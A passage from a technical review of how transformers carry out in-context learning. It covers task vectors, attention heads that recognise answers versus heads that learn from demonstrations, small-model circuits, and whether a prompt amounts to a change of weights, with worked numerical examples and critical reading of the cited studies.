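The model now multiplies the query by the rank-one matrix $y_v x_v^\top$, so every prediction is a multiple of $y_v$. Such a matrix cannot in general swap two vectors $x$ and $y$. Both would have to be multiples of $y_v$, and the swap would then work only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

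Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on tasks that run in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". They tested this with ten demonstrations in Llama-7B:

| Task | Task vector, one direction | Task vector, reverse direction | Task vector, both directions mixed | Demonstrations, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
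| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 98% | 100% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 73% | 83% |

The case-swapping task gives the clearest result, because the model is perfect with ordinary demonstrations and close to guessing with the vector. With the vector, it usually produced the right letter but chose upper or lower case almost at random. The two tasks where the vector succeeded also fit the prediction. Copying is $y = x$, and antonyms could be $y = -x$ if the model represents them as opposites. The translation results are harder to interpret, since mixing translation directions also hurts the model's performance when it has the demonstrations.

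The rank-one argument is too strong if taken literally. A model whose every answer is a multiple of one vector could not turn 26 different letters into 26 capitals either, yet the task vector worked for this task 91% of the time. The later layers of Llama-7B must supply most of the mapping, which the simplified transformer cannot do. A less mathematical explanation also fits the data. The vector may select one procedure the model already has, such as capitalizing a letter, whereas the mixed task requires choosing between two procedures based on the query.

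A task vector can also help more than a typical single demonstration. In Llama-13B, a task vector from ten demonstrations gave an average accuracy of 72.3% with no demonstrations in the final prompt, about the same as two ordinary demonstrations (72.9%). For tasks such as plurals and verb forms, it reached 85.2%, compared with 56.2% for one demonstration. The word "representative" in the new name fits these figures better than "average" would. Dong and colleagues also tried inserting a vector at every arrow of a prompt with four demonstrations. Average accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a vector at the last arrow alone. On the mixed-direction tasks, accuracy was 67.2% with no vector, 72.5% with a vector at every arrow and 70.4% with one at the last arrow, so several vectors help somewhat but don't remove the difficulty.

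### Which tokens carry a usable vector

Whether extraction works depends on which token the vector comes from. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied eight tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using five demonstrations per prompt. A probe on the last token of the demonstrations identified the task with 100% accuracy. They then averaged that token's state over ten prompts for one task and inserted the average into prompts for another. The model never switched to the inserted task at any of the 28 layers. Setting the token's state to zero at layer 14 did not hurt performance, so the model could do the task without the information the probe had found there.

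Replacing many states at once had more effect. Cheng and Zhang gave a model demonstrations of the task "repeat the word". When they replaced the states of all output tokens in the demonstrations at layer 8, the model wrote the word in uppercase in 94% of 50 trials. Replacing the states of the input tokens had no such effect. On average over three pairs of tasks, replacing the states of ten of about 19 output tokens transferred the task 10% of the time, while replacing all of them did so 90% of the time.

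Those are the favourable pairs. Across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, Cheng and Zhang report average transfer of 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Their full matrix of results, with ten trials per pair, averages about 12%. Transfer also depended on the form of the answer: it fell to zero between two tasks that differed only in whether a full stop followed the uppercase word, but was nearly perfect between sentiment tasks that used "positive/negative" and "good/bad". Cheng and Zhang conclude that these tokens store templates for the output rather than an abstract description of the task. Their results fit this conclusion, but such small samples can't establish it for in-context learning in general.

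The title is too strong, because the paper's single-position tests leave out the token immediately before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues took their vector. In Hendel and colleagues' test with conflicting tasks, the prompt still contained demonstrations of a different task from the vector's, but a single vector at the final arrow usually overrode them.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared token positions within the same prompts, using Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each demonstration had a question after "Q:" and an answer after "A:". For each formatting token, they took its state from a prompt with demonstrations and inserted it at the same place in a prompt without them. Only the state of the colon just before the answer reliably restored performance on the task. The states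 of the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A" had almost no effect on most tasks, even though a classifier could identify the task from any of them almost perfectly. The model apparently forms a usable representation of the task only where it is about to answer.

States taken from the colon after "Q" partly restored the task when the researchers inserted them at the colon before the answer. So some usable information is already present at the earlier colon, but the model doesn't use it there.

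Li and colleagues also found tasks on which the vector worked poorly even at the best position. In two of their 14 simple tasks, the model had to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved at this with more demonstrations, but vectors taken after 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. Counting may require the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a vector inserted at one layer might not trigger.

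When the prompt required a different operation on each of several words, inserting the vector typically produced only the first part of the answer. The model formed usable representations of each later part at the comma before it. For such tasks, the demonstrations still matter while the model writes its answer, so one vector inserted at the start cannot replace them.

### Splitting the effect of demonstrations

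Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured how much of the effect of demonstrations is constant. For each query $x$ and layer $\ell$, they took the hidden state at the last token with demonstrations and subtracted the state without them. They then split this difference into its average over all queries and a remainder:

$$h_\ell(D, x) - h_\ell(x) = \bar{\mathcal{F}}_\ell + \tilde{\mathcal{F}}_\ell(x)$$

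Suppose the demonstrations change a two-dimensional state by (3, 1) for "France" and (1, 3) for "Kenya". The shared part is (2, 2), and the remainders are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

A remainder exists even if demonstrations only add a constant shift. In the invented model with detectors, the shift leads one detector to add "Paris" and another to add "Nairobi", so the states have changed in different ways by the next layer. The size of the remainder therefore can't show whether demonstrations do more than add a constant shift. Gröger and colleagues instead tested two interventions. They first removed the demonstrations and added $\bar{\mathcal{F}}_\ell$ at every layer and token, to keep only the shared part of the demonstrations' effect. They also kept the demonstrations and subtracted $\bar{\mathcal{F}}_\ell$ in the same places, to remove that shared part.

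They ran these tests on 18 models with four demonstrations per prompt, and trained a LoRA in the same runs for comparison. The behaviours fall into three groups:

- four traits, such as answering in French or talking like a pirate
- three transformations, such as copying the input or returning its last word
- two maps, a letter cipher and a lookup table of words, whose arbitrary rules the models could not know from pretraining

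A separate experiment used four standard tasks: classifying news, judging sentiment, answering science questions and completing sentences. In the table, a gain is the improvement over the model without demonstrations or training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each percentage is the share of that gain that remained after an intervention.

| Measure | Traits | Transformations | Maps | Standard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
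| Gain from demonstrations | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Gain from LoRA | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Demonstrations, shared part only | 64% | 46% | gain too small | 42% |
| LoRA, shared part only | 87% | 89% | 70% | 83% |
| Demonstrations, shared part removed | −25% | −2% | gain too small | 39% |
| Demonstrations, random vector removed | 15% | 14% | gain too small | 80% |

The transformations give the firmest evidence that demonstrations do more than add a constant vector. The gain from demonstrations is large, and a fixed vector preserves only part of it (95% interval 40–52%), far less than it preserves for LoRA (82–95%). For traits, the interval is 47–92% and overlaps with LoRA's. Gröger and colleagues conclude that in-context learning depends more on the input than LoRA does and produces similar behaviour in a different way. The shared parts also point in unrelated directions, with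 a cosine similarity near zero. But the overall changes that demonstrations and LoRA make to the hidden states become more alike with depth, reaching a similarity of 0.74 in the last layers on the standard tasks.

The removal tests provide limited evidence. On traits and transformations, subtracting the shared part eliminated the whole gain, but subtracting a random vector of the same length removed about 85% of it. Most of the loss may therefore come from disturbing the model so heavily. The contrast is clearer on the standard tasks, where 80% of the gain remained after subtracting a random vector and only 39% after subtracting the shared part. Even there, subtracting the shared part made the model give every query the same answer in 35 of 216 runs.

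Demonstrations hardly helped on the maps, so we can't learn how models follow new rules in context by splitting the demonstrations' effect. The failure is striking because the prompt contained the complete table of 26 entries and four worked examples. It fits the view that prompts mostly elicit familiar tasks. But the result covers only one prompt format and models of at most 27 billion parameters, and Pan and colleagues found that large models learned arbitrary labels as the number of demonstrations grew.

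Small gains also make some percentages unreliable, and half of the runs on the standard tasks gained 0.033 or less. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on traits, the shared part kept 1,248% of a gain that rounds to zero. Both versions of Llama-3.1-8B had measurable gains on traits, but the instruction-trained version kept 102% of its gain and the other kept only 16%.

The scoring favours LoRA on two of the four traits, the pirate and the grumpy critic, because it measures overlap with the answers that the model gives when explicitly told to adopt the persona, and the LoRA was trained on such answers. In four models whose outputs the researchers read, demonstrations produced pirate language in 87–99% of answers, but by this score they achieved as little as 63% of the gain from training. Two other models often continued the list of demonstrations instead of just answering.

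The greatest uncertainty is how close the shared part comes to the best constant vector. Gröger and colleagues measured it only at the last token but added it at every token, including the query's. They also had to choose its strength, and tried multiplying it by 0.5, 1 and 2 for the behaviours and by as little as 0.05 for the standard tasks. Such low values may have been necessary because the change at each layer already includes what earlier layers contributed, so adding the full change at every layer could count the same contribution many times. LoRA's shared part avoids this problem because it consists only of what each adapted matrix adds. A better constant might therefore keep more than the 46% that this one kept.

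### Vectors from training

A constant vector can do much better when it is trained directly than when it is extracted from activations. Gröger and colleagues trained a "shift adapter", which learns one vector per layer and adds it at every token of every input. Its accuracy averaged 74.6% over 18 models and 17 tasks, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. They also compared it with three vectors extracted from activations, including the task vector of Hendel and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the model followed the intended behaviour, the trained shift scored 0.87 on the transformations and the best extracted vector scored 0.10.

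An extracted vector may fail because it is the wrong vector, or because the model needs information at several tokens or again later in the answer. Failure alone therefore doesn't show that the demonstrations interact with the query in a way no fixed vector could reproduce. Such an interaction would occur if a model labeled France "blick" by finding the most similar country in the prompt and copying its label. The relevant demonstration would then depend on the query, so a vector computed before the query arrives would have to hold the whole list of countries and labels.

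The success of a trained vector is also limited evidence, because it shows what a constant can achieve rather than what demonstrations do. But it undermines the step from "demonstrations act as a constant vector" to "demonstrations only identify a familiar task" in the argument for shallow adaptation. On the maps, where the rule was arbitrary and new, the trained shift gained 0.68, compared with LoRA's 0.87. A constant vector can therefore supply a rule that the model did not have, much as the single vector in Petrov and colleagues' constructed lookup model could encode any table of answers. Gröger and colleagues attribute the ability to use such a table to the frozen model, and the table's contents to the vector.

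A constant vector can even change attention within the query. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) trained two vectors and added them to the input tokens of models that answer questions about images. One vector goes to the final token and the words that introduce the answer, and the other to most of the rest of the prompt, including the question and the image. On a standard visual question-answering test, LLaVA-Interleave-7B scored 76.1 with these vectors, 68.6 with eight demonstrations and 27.7 with neither. The vectors contain about 8,000 numbers in total, and Ding and colleagues believe they mainly elicit answers the model already holds.

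Petrov and colleagues' limit on attention within one layer doesn't apply here, because these vectors alter the query's own tokens and therefore the attention scores. From the first layer on, the same two vectors can shift attention between the image and the question by an amount that depends on both.

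## Which layers and components do demonstrations engage?

A task vector shows what later layers can do with a summary of the demonstrations, but not which layers and attention heads use the demonstrations in an ordinary prompt. Zhang and colleagues claim that early layers capture the task information in a prompt and that its influence then weakens with depth. Studies of layers and heads can test this claim. They can also help show whether prompts change the computation, in the sense that different components produce the answer under different prompts.

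### The evidence that a prompt's influence fades

Zhang and colleagues cite two studies for this fading. The one by Yin and colleagues used no demonstrations. The other did use them, and it found that demonstration labels influence the answer more in deeper layers.

Yin and colleagues studied LLaVA-v1.5, which receives a picture as 576 tokens together with a written question. For each layer $\ell$, they computed a saliency score for every pair of tokens:

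$$I_\ell = \Big|\sum_h A_{h,\ell} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\Big|$$

Here $A_{h,\ell}$ is the attention pattern of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on the answer, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The score is high when one token attends to another and a small change in that attention would change the error. In a made-up example, an attention weight of 0.1 with a derivative of 0.4 scores 0.04, which is higher than the 0.01 for a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.02.

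In layers 1–3 of the 7-billion-parameter version, information flowed mainly from the image to the words of the question. In layers 8–16, the flow among the image tokens was stronger. When Yin and colleagues blocked attention from the question to the image in the first five layers, performance dropped sharply. Blocking it in later layers had much less effect.

So the content of the picture reaches the words early. But the picture is part of the query, so it corresponds to "France" in the running example, not to "Spain: Madrid". The written question is the closest thing to a task description in these prompts, and its tokens had by far the most influence on the answer. The average image token had only 0.03% as much.

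*Visual In-Context Learning for Large Vision-Language Models* replaces the image in each demonstration with a written summary, followed by a label such as an emotion, and leaves the query as an image. In its saliency analysis, on a dataset with eight emotions, the flow within the demonstrations from summaries to label words is strong in early layers and fades with depth, while the flow from label words to the position where the model answers becomes stronger. The labels therefore matter more to the answer in later layers.

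The analysis also finds that a flow involving the query image fades, but the paper describes this flow inconsistently. The text says it runs from the label words to the image, which would give the claim about fading some support. If it instead runs from the image to the answer position, as in the formula, the fading influence would be the query's.

### Gathering information early and using it late

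This pattern had already appeared in language models. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT2-XL and GPT-J classify sentiment, emotions, news topics and types of question, usually with one demonstration per class. It proposed that label words such as "positive" gather information from the demonstrations in early layers, and that the final token draws on them in later layers, from about the middle onwards (such as layers 25–48 in GPT2-XL).

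One test of the gathering stage prevented label words from attending to the text before them. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Blocking it in the last five layers, or for random words instead of labels, had almost no effect. The results were similar when the labels had no meaningful connection to the task, so the gathering doesn't seem to depend on what the label words mean.

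For the later stage, Wang and colleagues measured how well the final token's attention to each label word predicted the model's choice of label. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score approached 0.8 in deep layers. This is only a correlation, but an intervention also suggests that this attention affects the prediction. Training a separate multiplier for each head's attention to each label word raised GPT2-XL's accuracy by an average of 16.7%. They also replaced the full demonstrations with precomputed states of their label words, which made the models 1.8 times faster with little loss of performance.

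They compare this attention to a logistic regression. Let $q$ be the vector with which the final token scores other tokens, $k_i$ the vector against which it scores label word $i$, and $d$ the length of these vectors. The attention to label $i$ relative to another label $C$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{a_i}{a_C} = \frac{q \cdot (k_i - k_C)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In a logistic regression, $q$ would be the features of the input and $k_i - k_C$ the fitted coefficients. Here the coefficients come from the label words in the prompt, so different demonstrations can produce different classifiers even though the head always makes the same kind of comparison.

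GPT2-XL and GPT-J are small, old models, but the account partly fits Cheng and Zhang's finding that they could switch a Llama 3.2 model between some tasks by replacing the states of the demonstrations' output tokens.

In *Visual In-Context Learning for Large Vision-Language Models*, LLaVA-13B scored 0.32 on the emotion dataset both without demonstrations and with image demonstrations, but 0.72 with written summaries. The paper partly attributes the weakness of image demonstrations to images and words interacting in deeper layers, while label words gather information in shallow ones. This explanation is doubtful because Yin and colleagues found that visual content reached the words within the first few layers of a related model. The written summaries may simply describe the relevant features of each image more clearly.

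### Influence without attention

Demonstrations could influence the output just as much even if later layers attended to them less, because whatever earlier layers added to the final token's state remains there unless another component cancels it.

Yin and colleagues use the same property to speed up their models. Their method discards the less important image tokens partway through the network, which cuts computation by about 65% without reducing performance. The later layers cannot attend to the discarded tokens, but the words of the question already contain much of the information those tokens supplied.

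Hendel and colleagues' test with conflicting tasks showed that later layers rely on task information already in the final token's state. Blocking attention to the demonstrations from, say, layer 15 onwards would show whether those layers also need to attend to the demonstrations directly. If the model still answered "Paris", they would not, although the answer would still depend on information that earlier layers had taken from the demonstrations.

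### Induction heads

Many accounts of in-context learning centre on the induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed them. In the sequence "blick dorp fent blick", it would favour "dorp" as the next word. The simplest version needs two layers:

1. In the first layer, another head makes each token attend to the one before it and stores that token's identity in its state. The state of "dorp" now records that "blick" came before it.
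2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the final "blick" with these records. The record at "dorp" matches, so "dorp" receives most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies "dorp" into the final token's state, which makes "dorp" more probable as the next word.

The steps require no prior knowledge of these words and are the same for any other sequence. Like the TART module, an induction head can therefore follow a new pattern without changing its procedure.

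Copying is less useful in the prompt "Spain: Madrid, Japan: Tokyo, France:". An induction head at the last colon would copy a mixture of "Madrid" and "Tokyo", which followed the earlier colons. This mixture could give later layers evidence that the answer should be a capital, but not that it should be Paris. Yang and colleagues describe the same behaviour in sentiment prompts, where the head at the final colon attends to "positive" and "negative" after earlier colons. This suggests that induction heads mainly help a model recognise the possible answers.

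### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

Yang and colleagues tested this by scoring every head according to what it adds to the final token's state. Each label $y$ has a direction $w_y$ in that state, and moving the state in that direction makes the label more probable. The directions of all the labels in the demonstrations span a task subspace. If $a$ is a head's output and $y^*$ is the correct label, the scores are

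$$\text{recognition} = \lVert \mathrm{Proj}\,a \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert \mathrm{Proj}\,a \rVert}$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}\,a$ is the part of the output that lies in the task subspace.

For example, suppose the first two coordinates are the directions for "positive" and "negative", the third holds everything else, and "positive" is correct. A head that adds (3, 3, 1) scores 4.2 for recognition but 0 for learning, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that adds (1, −1, 5) scores only 1.4 for recognition, but its learning score of 1.4 is the highest possible in this example, because its only effect within the task subspace is to favour the correct label over the wrong one.

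The main experiments used Llama3-8B with eight demonstrations on seven classification datasets. Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads by each score and measured how often the model answered with one of the task's labels, correct or not. Removing the recognition heads lowered this share from nearly 100% to about 20%, which also capped accuracy at about 20%. Removing the learning heads lowered the share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, so the model still usually answered with one of the labels but chose the wrong one more often.

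Removing induction heads had almost the same effect as removing recognition heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning, about where randomly chosen heads would rank. In these classification tasks, induction heads therefore seem to contribute mainly to recognition, as the example with the colons suggests.

The recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels, while the learning heads attended more to the query. The recognition heads were also significantly deeper in the network, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that demonstrations mainly affect early layers. The scoring may exaggerate the difference in depth, because the recognition score increases with the size of a head's output and the learning score does not. A head that promotes the labels in a late layer may also rely on task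 information from earlier layers.

Whether different demonstrations engage different heads also matters for the shallow view. Yang and colleagues found that recognition heads overlapped considerably between datasets, whereas learning heads varied widely. This suggests that some components are task-specific. But the queries also differed between datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

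Yang and colleagues kept the texts in the prompts but replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, such as "1" for "positive". Removing the recognition heads then reduced accuracy much less than it had with the original labels. The most natural explanation is that other heads promoted the new labels. If so, changing only the labels in the demonstrations changed which components mattered. Yang and colleagues instead present the result as evidence that recognition and learning are largely independent. To show that different components were involved, they would need to identify the heads that promoted the new labels and rule out that accuracy simply had less room to fall.

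Scrambling the letters of the demonstration texts left nothing useful to learn from the pairs. Removing the learning heads then made little difference, but removing the recognition heads still severely hurt performance.

Yang and colleagues also built a function vector from each group's top heads. On classification, vectors from recognition heads consistently restored accuracy to the level of in-context learning, while vectors from learning heads had weaker effects. The order reversed when the model had to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of answers. Another language model gave the highest ratings to reviews produced with the vector from learning heads.

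Yang and colleagues explain these results geometrically. Recognition heads move the final state towards the task subspace, and learning heads turn it towards the correct label within that subspace. This geometric pattern largely follows from how they selected the heads, so the removal and insertion experiments provide stronger evidence that the two groups have different functions.

### Two circuits for predicting a sequence

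Researchers can trace a circuit more completely in a very small model. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each element was one of ten states. Each sequence came from one of $K$ Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

A model can predict the next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. This works even for a chain that was not in training, so it is a form of task learning. The model can instead use task recognition, identifying which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and predicting from the probabilities stored in its weights for that chain.

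Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the vector passed from one component to another with its average over many sequences, then measuring how much the predictions changed. They found that models use different circuits for counting and for recognition.

Counting relies on a statistical induction head, which attends to every match instead of copying from one. In the sequence C A B A C A B A, the state A has been followed by B twice and by C once. If the first layer has recorded each state's predecessor perfectly, the second layer gives a score of $\beta$ to positions whose predecessor is A and 0 to the rest. With $\beta = 3$, each matching position gets about 20 times as much attention as any other, and the head gives B a weight of about 62%, C 32% and A 6%. As $\beta$ grows, the weights approach the observed frequencies of two thirds for B and one third for C.

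For recognition, the second layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and builds an average:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The function $\lambda$ turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The last MLP, $\psi$, combines the average of these vectors, $\varphi_n$, with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next state. $\lambda$ must be nonlinear, because adding separate vectors for the two states would lose the order. For example, ABABABAB and AABBAABB contain equal numbers of A and B, so their averages would be almost the same even though their transitions differ.

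The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues replaced it with the average from another chain's sequence, the model's predictions followed that chain. So in this circuit, the demonstrations supply a compact cue to a familiar task, as the shallow view proposes.

The number of chains in training largely determined which circuit developed. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains learned to recognise them, while those trained on more first developed an induction head. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with fewer than about 7,000 chains, recognition would replace the induction head if training continued long enough. The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit develops faster. Slowing the growth of the induction circuit roughly doubled that threshold, and giving the model the identity of each chain raised it tenfold.

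These circuits appeared in different models or at different stages of training, so the experiment doesn't show a prompt switching one model between them. Each circuit also applies the same procedure to every sequence. Gibson and colleagues found that the averaging circuit can predict unfamiliar chains in some architectures. Finding an averaging circuit in a model therefore doesn't show that the model only recognises tasks.

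### Choosing what to extract next

A deeper model could use what one layer finds in the demonstrations to determine what the next layer extracts. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, studied this possibility in small transformers. Each prompt contained examples of a linear rule

$$y = \theta^\top x + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is noise and $\theta$ varies between prompts. The model had to predict $y$ for a new $x$.

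Each layer condenses the examples into $d$ numbers, which act as measurements of $\theta$, and adds them to a running summary. A model with $L$ layers therefore makes $M = dL$ measurements. Raj and Reddy compared models with the same $M$, so a deep model could not do better just by taking more measurements. In a one-layer model, all $M$ measurements are fixed in advance, whereas in a deep model, later measurements can depend on the results of earlier ones.

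This freedom helps only when the result of one measurement changes which measurement would be most useful next. If $\theta$ follows a Gaussian distribution, the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the values measured so far, so in theory one layer is as good as many. The trained models also performed about equally well.

Raj and Reddy then drew $\theta$ from a tree. A small tree has three coordinates, a root and its left and right children. The root is positive or negative, and its sign determines which child has a nonzero value. An adaptive model measures the root and then only the relevant child. A one-layer model doesn't know which child matters, so with two measurements it might take the root and the combination

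$$\frac{\theta_{\text{left}} + \theta_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This fixed strategy captures whichever child is nonzero but shrinks its value by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, while the noise stays the same size. The tree in the experiments had eight levels, and at the lowest, which had 128 nodes, the same strategy would shrink the value by a factor of about 11. According to the theory, noise would limit the fixed strategy to roughly three levels and the adaptive one to roughly six.

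The trained models behaved largely as predicted. Deep models had lower errors than one-layer models given the same number of measurements, and the one-layer models matched the best fixed strategy that Raj and Reddy could compute. The deep models still did worse than the adaptive strategy, so they had not learned to adapt as well as possible.

At each layer, the model uses its running summary to compute the matrices that set the layer's measurement. To test this mechanism, Raj and Reddy recorded these matrices for one prompt and inserted them into a run on another prompt, from a chosen layer onwards. The error rose sharply when the two values of $\theta$ lay on branches that separated near the root and the swap began in an early layer, which would not happen if the model took the same measurements for every prompt. The error did not rise sharply when the values were close together in the tree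 or the swap began late.

This is direct evidence against a fixed pathway in these models. The trained weights were the same for both prompts, but what the earlier layers computed from the demonstrations determined what the later layers extracted. If large language models work similarly, early layers might establish that the answers are capitals, and that result might determine which information later heads take from "France". The premise that the query follows the same pathway under every prompt would then be false.

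The result may not carry over directly. The main architecture uses a simplified form of attention and lets an MLP compute the measurement matrices, a direct form of control that PromptPath also adds with its router and expert library. Raj and Reddy repeated the swapping experiment in a conventional linear-attention transformer, which makes this design a less likely explanation for the result. They also found that depth still helped with ordinary softmax attention. But the benefit of depth depends on tasks having a hierarchical structure, and it isn't known how closely the tasks in ordinary text match this structure.

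A more serious limitation is that, in the main architecture, the new $x$ affects nothing until the last MLP combines it with the finished summary. A defender of shallow adaptation could object that only the reading of the demonstrations adapts, while every query goes through the same final step. Language models don't separate reading the demonstrations from processing the query, because the query's tokens can attend to the demonstrations in every layer. Testing the objection would require swapping, between two prompts, the vectors that the query's tokens use for attention and checking whether the answer changes.

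### When the model selects its own experts

In a mixture-of-experts language model, the path through the network literally depends on the input. Such a model has many MLPs, or experts, in a layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{k \in S(h)} g_k(h)\,E_k(h)$$

Here $h$ is the token's state, $S(h)$ is the set of experts that the router selects, $E_k$ is one of those experts, and $g_k$ sets its weight. After the first attention layer, the state of the colon in "France:" can contain information from the demonstrations. The router could therefore send the same colon to different experts in the capital and language prompts.

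Zhang and colleagues state that most mixture-of-experts methods route tokens by features of their content rather than by explicit information about the task. They cite earlier work for this, but their experiments don't measure how demonstrations affect routing in a language model. A token's state can also contain both kinds of information. Suppose a router picks the highest-scoring expert, and the top two experts score 2.0 and 1.8 for the colon without demonstrations. If demonstrations raise only the second score by 0.5, the router will switch experts without receiving an explicit description of the task.

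A researcher could record which experts process the tokens of "France:" under capital prompts and under language prompts of the same length. The selections would show an effect of the task only if they differed more between the two tasks than between different sets of capital demonstrations. Even then, two experts might do nearly the same thing. The researcher could test this by forcing the model to use the language prompt's experts on the capital prompt and checking whether it still answers "Paris".

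## Is a prompt equivalent to a change of weights?

In a mixture-of-experts model, the prompt can affect which stored weights process a token. Some researchers claim more broadly that giving any transformer a prompt is equivalent to changing its weights. Whether this contradicts the shallow view depends largely on the kind of equivalence. A model that used its demonstrations as training data would be learning from them in a strong sense. But an equation that can rewrite any prompt as a weight change might explain nothing about how the model works.

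### Demonstrations as training data

A prominent version of the claim comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a model. It changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples.

Suppose that a model predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ as $\omega x$, where $\omega$ holds its weights. After one step of size $\eta$ on the demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, its prediction for a query $x$ would be

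$$\omega x - \eta \sum_i (\omega x_i - y_i)\,(x_i^\top x)$$

Each demonstration corrects the prediction by its own error, multiplied by the similarity between its input and the query. An attention head can produce the same correction with $\omega$ unchanged if it uses linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the normalisation. Such a head outputs

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q)$$

where $q$ and $k_i$ are the vectors that the head compares to score demonstration $i$ for the query, and $v_i$ is what it copies from that demonstration. If $q$ is $x$, $k_i$ is $x_i$ and $v_i$ is the error multiplied by $-\eta$, the head's output is exactly the correction.

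For example, let $\omega$ start at 0 and let the demonstrations be (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule "double the input". A step of size 0.1 raises $\omega$ to 1, so the trained model predicts 3 for an input of 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6. The attention head reaches the same 3 by adding 0.6 from the first demonstration and 2.4 from the second.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives weight matrices that let one attention layer and one linear layer carry out such a step. Dherin, Munn and colleagues chose the matrices for this purpose, so the construction shows only that a transformer could work this way. The paper also reports that von Oswald and colleagues found similar updates in linear transformers trained to learn in context. A transformer that worked this way would learn new rules through a fixed pathway, as the TART module does.

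Dai, Sun and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), where they describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. According to Dherin and colleagues, the formal analysis still assumes linear attention, although the experiments use large GPT models and language tasks. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) challenged the step from constructed models to pretrained ones in a position paper, *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*

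There are good reasons to doubt this equivalence. The construction puts each input and its label in the same token, whereas "Spain" and "Madrid" are separate tokens in text, so other heads would first have to combine them. Ordinary attention also normalises its weights, unlike the attention in the construction. And a model that trained on its demonstrations should perform noticeably worse when their labels are random, yet Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered most models' scores by only a few points. This result isn't decisive, because one small training step from a good starting point might do little harm.

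### Rewriting a shift as a weight change

The main result of Dherin and colleagues needs neither linear attention nor any particular training. Let $a$ be the vector that enters the MLP at the query's last token when there are no demonstrations, and let $a+\delta$ be the vector that enters with them. Let $W$ be the first matrix of the MLP, multiplying a state written as a column. We want a changed matrix that gives the same result from the original input:

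$$W(a+\delta) = (W+\Delta W)\,a$$

Subtracting $Wa$ from both sides leaves $\Delta W a = W\delta$, and one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

because $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$. The rest of the MLP then receives exactly the same numbers as it would with the demonstrations. The change has rank one, like a LoRA update with an inner dimension of 1. In a full transformer block, the running sum also carries $\delta$ past the MLP, so the block needs a further correction, a vector added to its output.

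A two-dimensional example shows how much $\Delta W$ depends on the query. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and suppose that the demonstrations always add $\delta = (0,1)$. For two queries with different vectors $a$, the formula gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \text{ for } a=(1,0), \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \text{ for } a=(0,1)$$

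With its own matrix, the first query gives (1, 1) and the second gives (0, 2), which are the correct results. If we swap the matrices, neither has any effect, because the formula picks the smallest possible change, which doesn't affect inputs at right angles to $a$. The demonstrations had the same effect on both queries, but the equivalent weight changes differ. The identity therefore doesn't show that a prompt is equivalent to one new set of weights for a task.

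Nor do different values of $\Delta W$ show that the prompt treats the queries differently. If we drop the requirement that the change be as small as possible, one matrix serves both:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

But this matrix fails on a third query, $a=(1,1)$, which it maps to $(1,3)$, whereas the demonstrations would give $(1,2)$. No other matrix works for all three queries, because a matrix that adds $\delta$ to each of the first two vectors must add $2\delta$ to their sum.

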